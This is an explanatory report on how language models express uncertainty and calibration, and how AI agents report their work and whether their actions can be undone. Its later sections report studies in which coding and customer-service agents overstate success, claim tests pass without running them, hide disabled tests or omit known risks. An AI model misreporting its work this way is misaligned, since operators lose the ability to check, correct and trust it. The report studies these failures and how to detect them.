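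Guo, Tsai and Lin (*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, 2025) argue that most uncertainty measures don't tell users why an answer is uncertain or how to reduce the uncertainty. They keep aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and add two more sources, surface form (trouble with the wording of a question) and operational uncertainty (errors made while generating an answer). To measure the four, they repeatedly have a model reword a question, clarify it, answer it and check its answer. Changes in wording count as surface form uncertainty, and changes in meaning during clarification count as aleatoric. Variation among the checked answers counts as epistemic, and any difference between the first answers and the checked ones counts as operational.

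Guo and colleagues then tested whether each score could pick out questions that a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. Across four small models and three sets of questions, the epistemic score had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.96. The aleatoric score had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.53, about as good as guessing. They attribute this to the questions being short and clear. Part of the epistemic score's success is built into the test, since a model whose answers vary a lot can't be right most of the time. The results therefore don't establish that the four scores identify four separate causes.

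*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a category that does fit the closed factory. "Ontological" uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an analysis has the right variables, categories and type of model. If the lender's model has no field for a local employer, it cannot represent the closure. People can name this kind of uncertainty, but it is hard to see how the model could quantify it.

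### The case for the split

In reply to Kirchhof and colleagues, *JUCAL* argues that the dispute over the straight line disappears once developers use models flexible enough to fit the curve. When only certain repayment and certain default remain, it recommends treating the epistemic uncertainty as very high and not worrying about whether another case is higher still. Above all, it suggests defining the two kinds of uncertainty by what reduces them, which people can test.

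In its own experiments on text classification, *JUCAL* found that estimated epistemic uncertainty fell with more training examples on all six datasets for one version of the method and on five for another. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that the split reflects a real difference, although *JUCAL* describes the estimates as noisy and the experiments as too limited. The split also depends on what counts as an example. A longer payment history reduces aleatoric uncertainty if each borrower is one example, because it adds facts about a case, but it reduces epistemic uncertainty if each monthly payment is an example, because it adds cases.

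*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even the uncertainty about a fair coin toss can change category, because someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. It concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the terms remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which new examples to collect, as long as researchers say what they mean by them.

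The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that it is useful to ask what would reduce an uncertainty, and the critics' best evidence is against the numerical estimates used to answer that question. For example, a lender has good reason to tell an applicant that a payslip would help, but little reason to include separate aleatoric and epistemic percentages in the refusal letter.

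### Do people respond to the type of uncertainty?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the type of uncertainty makes any difference to people. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, presented at the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Showing either type of uncertainty reduced participants' reliance on the AI, and uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from the limits of the model's knowledge. Both types also modestly raised participants' satisfaction and how useful they found the system. An earlier abstract, *Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), apparently about the same experiment, reports that showing low uncertainty increased trust compared with showing the prediction alone.

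The stronger reaction to randomness is odd, because if an outcome really is down to chance, a person's guess will be no better than the AI's, and they have little reason to abandon its estimate. They have more reason to do so when the AI lacks knowledge that they may have. One possible justification is that "randomness" often includes facts that nobody gave the model, and a person may know some of them, as the refused applicant knows about the new job.

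*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking et al., 2025) did not find the same difference. In two experiments with 80 people each, participants guessed house prices, saw an AI's price range and could revise their guesses. In one experiment, each range had one label, either "data uncertainty" or "knowledge uncertainty". People moved less towards the AI's estimate as the ranges widened, but the label made no significant difference. They moved slightly less when the label was "knowledge uncertainty", which is the opposite of the AMCIS result. The AI's errors in this experiment grew with the width of the range regardless of the label, so participants were right to treat both labels alike.

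In the other experiment, some participants saw only the overall range, while others also saw how much each type of uncertainty contributed to it. On average, the first group moved 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate and the second 45%, which is not a significant difference. When uncertainty was high, people who saw the breakdown rejected the advice outright more often, but this came from an exploratory analysis and was only borderline significant for knowledge uncertainty. With about 40 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants had also completed a tutorial and passed a test on the types of uncertainty before they started, unlike a loan applicant reading a refusal letter.

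## Tests of AI systems: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A loan officer needs to know whether the uncertainty given with an estimate is believable, however the lender labels it. To test a model's stated confidence, researchers give it questions with known answers, ask how sure it is of each answer and count how many it gets right. In tests from 2026, some models' average confidence was within a few percentage points of their accuracy, while one model's was 65 points too high. A model's confidence could also match its accuracy well on one task and badly on another.

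### How researchers score confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Overstating confidence raises the score. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it always states 100%.

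To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then finds the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. ECE is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 95% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The differences are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.075.

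The table applies both scores to the three hypothetical lending systems described earlier, each of which was right about eight loans out of ten.

| System | Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all ten | 0.160 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% for the eight right, 90% for the two wrong | 0.162 | 0.172 | 1.0 |
| C | 100% for five, all right; 60% for five, three right | 0.120 | 0 | 0.81 |

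Systems A and B have almost the same Brier score, A because it has no discrimination and B because it is badly calibrated. ECE does not detect A's fault. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model gets a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, all of B's answers fall into the top one, but bins narrow enough to separate 90% from 99% would raise its ECE to 0.188. A test that reports only one of these scores therefore leaves out information a user may need.

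### Answering questions

For *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The rest covered exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The best Brier score was 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the worst was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

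ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because the models being compared tied at 0.103 to three decimal places. Better evidence is that several of the five models below the guessing baseline had reasonable accuracy. Within each family, larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better, and Flash-Lite was among the newest. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence and were right much more often than that. The researchers call this underconfidence, though it may also mean that some wrong options were easy to rule out.

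Multiple-choice questions are simpler than most office work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested six models on searching folders of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and got 89.4% right. Fable 5's confidence was also more useful for finding mistakes. A user could have caught 8 of its 13 errors by rechecking the 26 answers, about a fifth of the total, where its confidence was below 90%.

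Adding irrelevant documents lowered every model's accuracy. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the fuller folders came with confidence of 80% or more. But the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong over details such as date format, and a later rescoring lowered the share to about 50%. The grading errors also make the models look more overconfident than they were, so the 16-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol may be an overestimate.

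*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether language models decline to choose an answer when none of the available ones is right. Demir took passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and removed the description of what that case decided. Models had to pick the missing description from five options or choose "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six general-purpose language models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those items.

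The main test didn't ask these models for their confidence, but a pilot with 1,000 items asked GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Luna picked a description in 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. The confidence figures were still somewhat useful, because treating every answer with confidence below 0.90 as "none" removed many of the wrong picks. But a law firm would need a set of cases with known answers to find that threshold, and a lawyer who saw "91%" beside a single citation would have no reason to doubt it.

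A result from October 2026 looks like clear progress. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 86% confidence and got 25% of the matches right, a gap of 60 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and got 63% right, a gap of 1 point. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes stating that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text, while GPT-4o never declined.

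But GPT-5.6 Sol, like system A, was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and accuracy was −0.015. Some newer models from other companies had not improved either. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time. These results come from only three texts, which Lee chose because the youngest writer sounded the most formal.

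Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, and their order reversed.

| Task | Model | Average confidence | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions, relevant documents only | Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.4 |
| Financial questions, relevant documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 |
| Matching texts to writers | Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | −27 |
| Matching texts to writers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | +1 |

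If a developer publishes only one calibration figure for a model, a lender can learn little from it about how well the model's stated confidence will match its accuracy on loan applications. The lender needs a test on the kind of applications it handles.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

An engineer who gives an agent a job may want to know how likely the agent is to succeed. For *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then inspected each result, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct. This differs from asking whether an agent's own report of finished work is true.

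| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The predictions were also poor at separating successes from failures, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Predictions made before work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. In one case, the first estimate was 45% because the agent would have to know an exact setting name without looking it up. After seeing plausible code, the reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

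Falling confidence during a task was no better as a warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence averaged 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% three-quarters of the way through. It fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 38 on tasks that failed, so an engineer who stopped every run with falling confidence would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs helped more. It reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a standard statistical correction to the original estimates reduced ECE to 0.01. But the original estimates distinguished so poorly between successful and failed tasks that the corrected estimate must be about 35% for nearly every task,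 which wouldn't show an engineer which ones to inspect. With Claude Opus 4.5, the search for bugs lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so it may have added real information.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

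The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few attempts would do well to start at the top of the list, but should expect most attempts to fail. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the list was made, because if a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of the problems it rates highly will contain more of those it has overrated. The test also doesn't measure how good its forecasts are below 50%.

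### What a model expresses and what it computes

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time and used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its answers. In their own analysis of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%. Some models usually used emphatic words when they were right and hedging words when they were wrong, while others did the reverse.

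Such results don't show whether a model's words misrepresent its internal confidence or whether that confidence is itself wrong. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date in nine runs out of ten and adds "almost certainly" each time. The wording is a poor guide to accuracy, but it fits how consistently the model gives that answer. Researchers call the match between expressed and internal confidence faithfulness. To measure it, they need to estimate internal confidence, which they do in three main ways.

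- **Token probabilities.** If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the developer can look up the probability it gave to that token. For longer answers, the developer averages over many tokens. A low figure may only mean that the model could have worded the same answer in several ways.
- **Hidden states.** These are the numbers a network computes between reading a question and producing an answer. Researchers look for patterns in them that go with right answers, or use them to work out how much each step of an argument depends on earlier ones. This requires access to the inside of the model, which companies seldom give outsiders.
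- **Agreement of repeated samples.** If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the estimate is 70%. Anyone who can use the model can do this, but it costs ten runs and, as noted earlier, misses any error the runs share.

Token probabilities can be a better guide to accuracy than the confidence a model states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. This suggests that a user who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a yes has mostly learned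 that the model stands by its answer. The same pattern appeared in four models that reason at length before answering. Many such models don't let users see token probabilities.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured faithfulness throughout the written reasoning that such models produce. They tested seven models on five datasets covering mathematics, science, law, multi-step puzzles and expert questions. Each reasoning step gets a score of

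F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the estimated internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A step that sounds 90% sure when internal confidence is 60% scores 0.7. Another AI model rated decisiveness, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

The three estimates of internal confidence (C) disagreed, even though all came from the same written reasoning. On a set of very hard expert questions, the internal confidence of the model QwQ-32B averaged 82% when estimated from hidden states, 70% from repeated samples and 61% from token probabilities. Its wording conveyed about 55% confidence. That was slightly too cautious compared with the token-probability estimate and much too cautious compared with the hidden-state estimate, but far too confident given that the model was right only 11% of the time.

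The three methods may disagree partly because of how confidence is scaled. To put token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, Gani and colleagues divide an average by 8 and cap the result, and a different divisor would change the faithfulness score. But the methods also ranked answers differently. Decisive wording was correlated with token-based confidence across whole answers (0.63) but barely with agreement between samples (0.10). A developer who advertises a model as "faithful" should therefore name the method used to measure faithfulness.

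Training models to reason can make their wording a less faithful reflection of their internal confidence. After such training, the decisiveness of one small model's wording (Qwen2.5-7B) fell from 96% to 58% on graduate-level science questions, while the confidence estimated from its hidden states stayed at about 92%. Prompting reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference.

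Direct training on hedging words has worked better, at least for short factual answers from models that don't reason at length. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling ten answers to each question, adding a phrase that reflects how much the samples agree, such as "likely" for 55–70%, and training the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to internal confidence and 1 means that it matches perfectly, one model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 points. The method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, so a model that always makes the same mistake would learn to call that mistake certain.

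### Penalising guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the overconfidence to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing instead of admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess. In Sánchez's test, for example, the scoring gave no credit for declining to answer, and no model declined.

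They propose that the instructions for each test state a confidence threshold t, and that each wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. Here is what that means for a model with a 70% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
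|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.4 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −2.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because if only a separate test penalized false answers, guessing would still raise scores on all the others. Like any confidence threshold, this works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol was not in the text-matching test.

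Developers can also include the penalty in the reward during training and state the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an early attempt failed. The training method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the answers are right and half wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a 50% threshold, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After the division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The paper's method leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties do not dominate training.

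With these changes, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions a small model declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still 9 points below the 90% threshold, so a user could raise the threshold to make the model more cautious but could not count on accuracy reaching that level.

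Another option is to reward a model for giving accurate probabilities. Demir's legal test included four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe trains one of them, Jev, by comparing its probabilities with what turned out to be true. In the pilot, two decision models had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna. Teaching a model good calibration for a narrow task can also take few resources. Demir trained a small general-purpose model on 10,000 similar items with known answers, and its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.023. The test items came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on other legal work.

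Calibrated probabilities don't remove the trade-off between wrong answers and unnecessary caution. Jev picked a description in 30% of the items that had no correct one, fewer than any other model, but it also chose "none" in 26% of the items that did have one. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models, the figures were 38% and 4%. A lawyer can combine the two types of model by accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agrees. Using the most accurate decision model this way reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but raised unnecessary checks from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is nine fewer errors and about ten more unnecessary checks per 100 citations, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation could lead a court to penalise the lawyer and a check takes a few minutes.

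## Tests of AI agents: whether work reports are true and actions can be undone

An engineer who gives a coding agent a two-hour job usually starts checking the result from a short message such as "Fixed the login bug, all tests pass." This is a work report, the agent's own account of what it did and what it achieved. There is normally also a full record of every command and file change, but few people have time to read it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

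An agent's work report doesn't need to list every action, but it shouldn't mislead the people and agents who use it. The operator uses it to decide whether to accept the work, and another agent may rely on it when resuming the job later. A report can mislead them by making a false claim, such as "all tests pass" when the agent never ran the tests, or by omitting something important, such as the fact that the tests passed only after the agent disabled one. Omissions are harder to catch because they give the operator no claim to check against the record.

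### False claims

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. In about 23% of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent had misreported its work. That share grew over time, even as such episodes became less common overall.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from these complaints. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, and compared each claim with the record. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause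 only after the user complained. Its code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

Two of the researchers sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent the change to the wrong repository |
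| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A rule that a program prints no completion message in its trial mode, which the user's own output contradicted |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |

False claims often appear alongside good work, which makes them hard to spot. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent the change to the wrong place. The shares cover only false claims that a user caught and an agent admitted. Users notice when a program still crashes, but they may never find out that an explanation was wrong, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all false claims.

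To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one work report from each where possible, which gave them 435. One researcher checked the claims against the record and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the evidence, some of which may have turned out to be true. Claims that the researchers could not settle did not count against a report, which lowers the figure. All the sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ.

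After a user challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and testing between messages, but include work that was needed anyway, such as sending the change to the right repository. Nobody has measured the harm caused by false claims that users missed.

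Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more believable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. Nine of the coding agents' final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed that work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, but with so few reports, the true rate of contradictions among such admissions could still be as high as about 13%.

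Comparing an agent's report with its original plan is a poor way to check whether the report is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. A report that matches the plan may therefore come from an agent that followed the plan or from one that departed from it.

Most of this evidence comes from coding, but Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found the same problem in simulated customer service. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, agents told the customer the job was done. The rate was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that independent checking may suppress false claims, but telecom was the only setting with such checking, and its tasks differ in other ways.

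### Automatic checks

If more than a third of reports contain an unfaithful claim, operators need to check reports routinely, not only when something looks suspicious. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this called FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the record, using the four categories as a guide. It then gives a verdict on each claim and the evidence for that verdict. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

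They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful and that the methods performed as follows.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the simple question scored 80.42%. Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms, giving equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the tool, so the labels and the tool may share mistakes. Some "false alarms" are also debatable. In one, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked for the file.

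Other attempts to use language models as checkers have gone worse. Advani gave five models full transcripts of customer-service tasks and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Even when given the task's requirements, no model scored an AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. The models tended to accept confident closing language as proof. Advani also trained a simple classifier on word patterns in runs with known outcomes, and it reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks.

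Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a similar experience when they asked a model whether the record supported each claim. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported, compared with 36% in hand coding. One of the unsupported claims was "All tests pass", from an agent that had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. An operator who sees a "verified" label on a report should ask how often the checker agrees with people, and should look at the evidence it cites before doing anything with serious consequences.

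### Omissions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much an operator could learn from reports alone. They had agents work on 37 known problems in open-source Python projects in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model picked out facts from the record so far, such as a failed attempt or a known risk, and wrote a question and a reference answer about each one. The same model, without the reference answers, then answered the questions from either the agent's reports alone or a fuller view of the work. It also graded the answers, giving half marks for partly right ones. The researchers dropped 56 questions, nearly all because the model could not answer them even from the full record, which left 4,799.

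| What the reader had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The terminal output was about four times as long as the reports and still left out much of what the agent had done and worked out. When the researchers asked the agent the questions, it scored 93.6%. So the agent could nearly always supply the information on request, but an operator would have to know about a problem to ask about it.

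Reports on successful repairs had the same weakness. In 30 tasks, hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, but the final reports still scored 34.8 points below the full record, even though the agents had just been asked to assess the remaining risks. One agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It had worked out that, on sites with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out, but it left this out of its reports.

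Some of the missing facts may not matter to an operator. Two models judged which questions in a sample were relevant to a supervisor's decisions, and the gap was 36.1 points on the questions both called relevant. Both models called two-thirds of the questions relevant, which is a generous standard, and no human supervisor took part.

The reports often mentioned the missing fact, but too briefly to be useful. Two people examined 195 facts that the model had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that 55% of the gap came from facts mentioned too briefly, and the other estimated 59%. For example, one agent reported that it had tested its work with a fake database program, but didn't explain that it had written two scripts or what each one was for.

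Xu and colleagues then took 99 such cases and added another bare mention of the fact to the report. The score changed by −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A sentence like "I had some trouble with the baseline test" shows that something happened, but not what failed, why, or whether the agent fixed it. Adding evidence from the record instead produced a score 18.9 points higher than adding the bare mention. Part of that gain was inevitable, because the researchers used the reference answers to choose the evidence.

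Better writing can recover some of the loss without making reports longer. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length, the score on a subset of the work rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model to focus on facts that reports usually omit brought no detectable further gain. Longer reports did better. In a separate test, adding an ordinary summary left the score at about 52%, but adding a summary of roughly 5,700 characters that targeted the usual omissions raised it to about 69%. An operator could therefore instruct the agent to always list failed attempts, workarounds and anything it did not check.

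Because one model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, the size of the gap might have depended on that model. The researchers repeated the whole measurement with a model from DeepSeek and found a gap of 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. Human graders gave similar scores. These checks make it unlikely that the gap is specific to one model. They don't show how much a busy engineer would learn from the same reports.

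### When the agent itself doesn't know

An agent can report accurately only if it has detected what happened. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models that each controlled a simulated body through 100 household tasks. The simulator sometimes interfered without giving an error message, for instance by making the agent drop something. At each step, the model had to report which parts of the task were complete, what had just changed and how confident it was. These answers could be checked against the simulator's true state, so the results don't depend on a model's grading.

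In the last third of a task, all eight models overestimated their progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. They often missed setbacks. One model dropped a piece of bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was in view on the floor. Another picked up a mop, dropped it and reported "no change" with 99% confidence, because it focused on the cleaning it had failed to do.

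The models were generally overconfident, like the coding agents that overestimated their chances of success. But their confidence still helped separate right judgements from wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.53 (barely better than chance) to 0.93, depending on the model and type of judgement.

### Which actions can be undone

Once an operator knows that an agent has made a mistake, they need to know whether anyone can reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to recover from errors. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) borrows a classification from database research. Besides actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, it distinguishes three classes.

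| Class | What recovery is possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete; editing a file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action makes the outcome acceptable, usually at a cost | Sending a message and then a correction; booking a ticket and cancelling it for a fee |
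| Irreversible | No further action can put things right at a reasonable cost | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data |

A better model would not change these classes, because it could not unsend an email either. Zhai and colleagues conclude that keeping options open requires changing the tools or the order of the work. For example, a lender's agent could draft all of the day's refusal letters but send none until a loan officer has reviewed them.

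The same action can belong to different classes in different circumstances. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, because the recipients can't forget what they have read. Each view suits some emails. A correction is enough if the agent sent the wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sent an applicant's bank statements to a stranger. Payments vary too, since a prompt refund may be enough but a late one may leave somebody unable to pay their rent.

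A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classifications for 536 tools that agents can use, on a scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". One of them then reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system and agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 tools. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

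### Where an expected undo failed

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo methods work, using invented files, databases and drafts. The simplest method saves a copy of a file before the agent edits it and restores the copy if something goes wrong. This worked when nobody else had edited the file, but when someone had changed a different paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy erased their work along with the agent's mistake. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. If the agent and the other person had changed the same line, this method stopped and left the file unchanged.

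An undo failed less obviously in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. The draft list classed saving a version (a "commit") as fully restorable because Git has a command that undoes the last commit. The command worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent made the commit partway through merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

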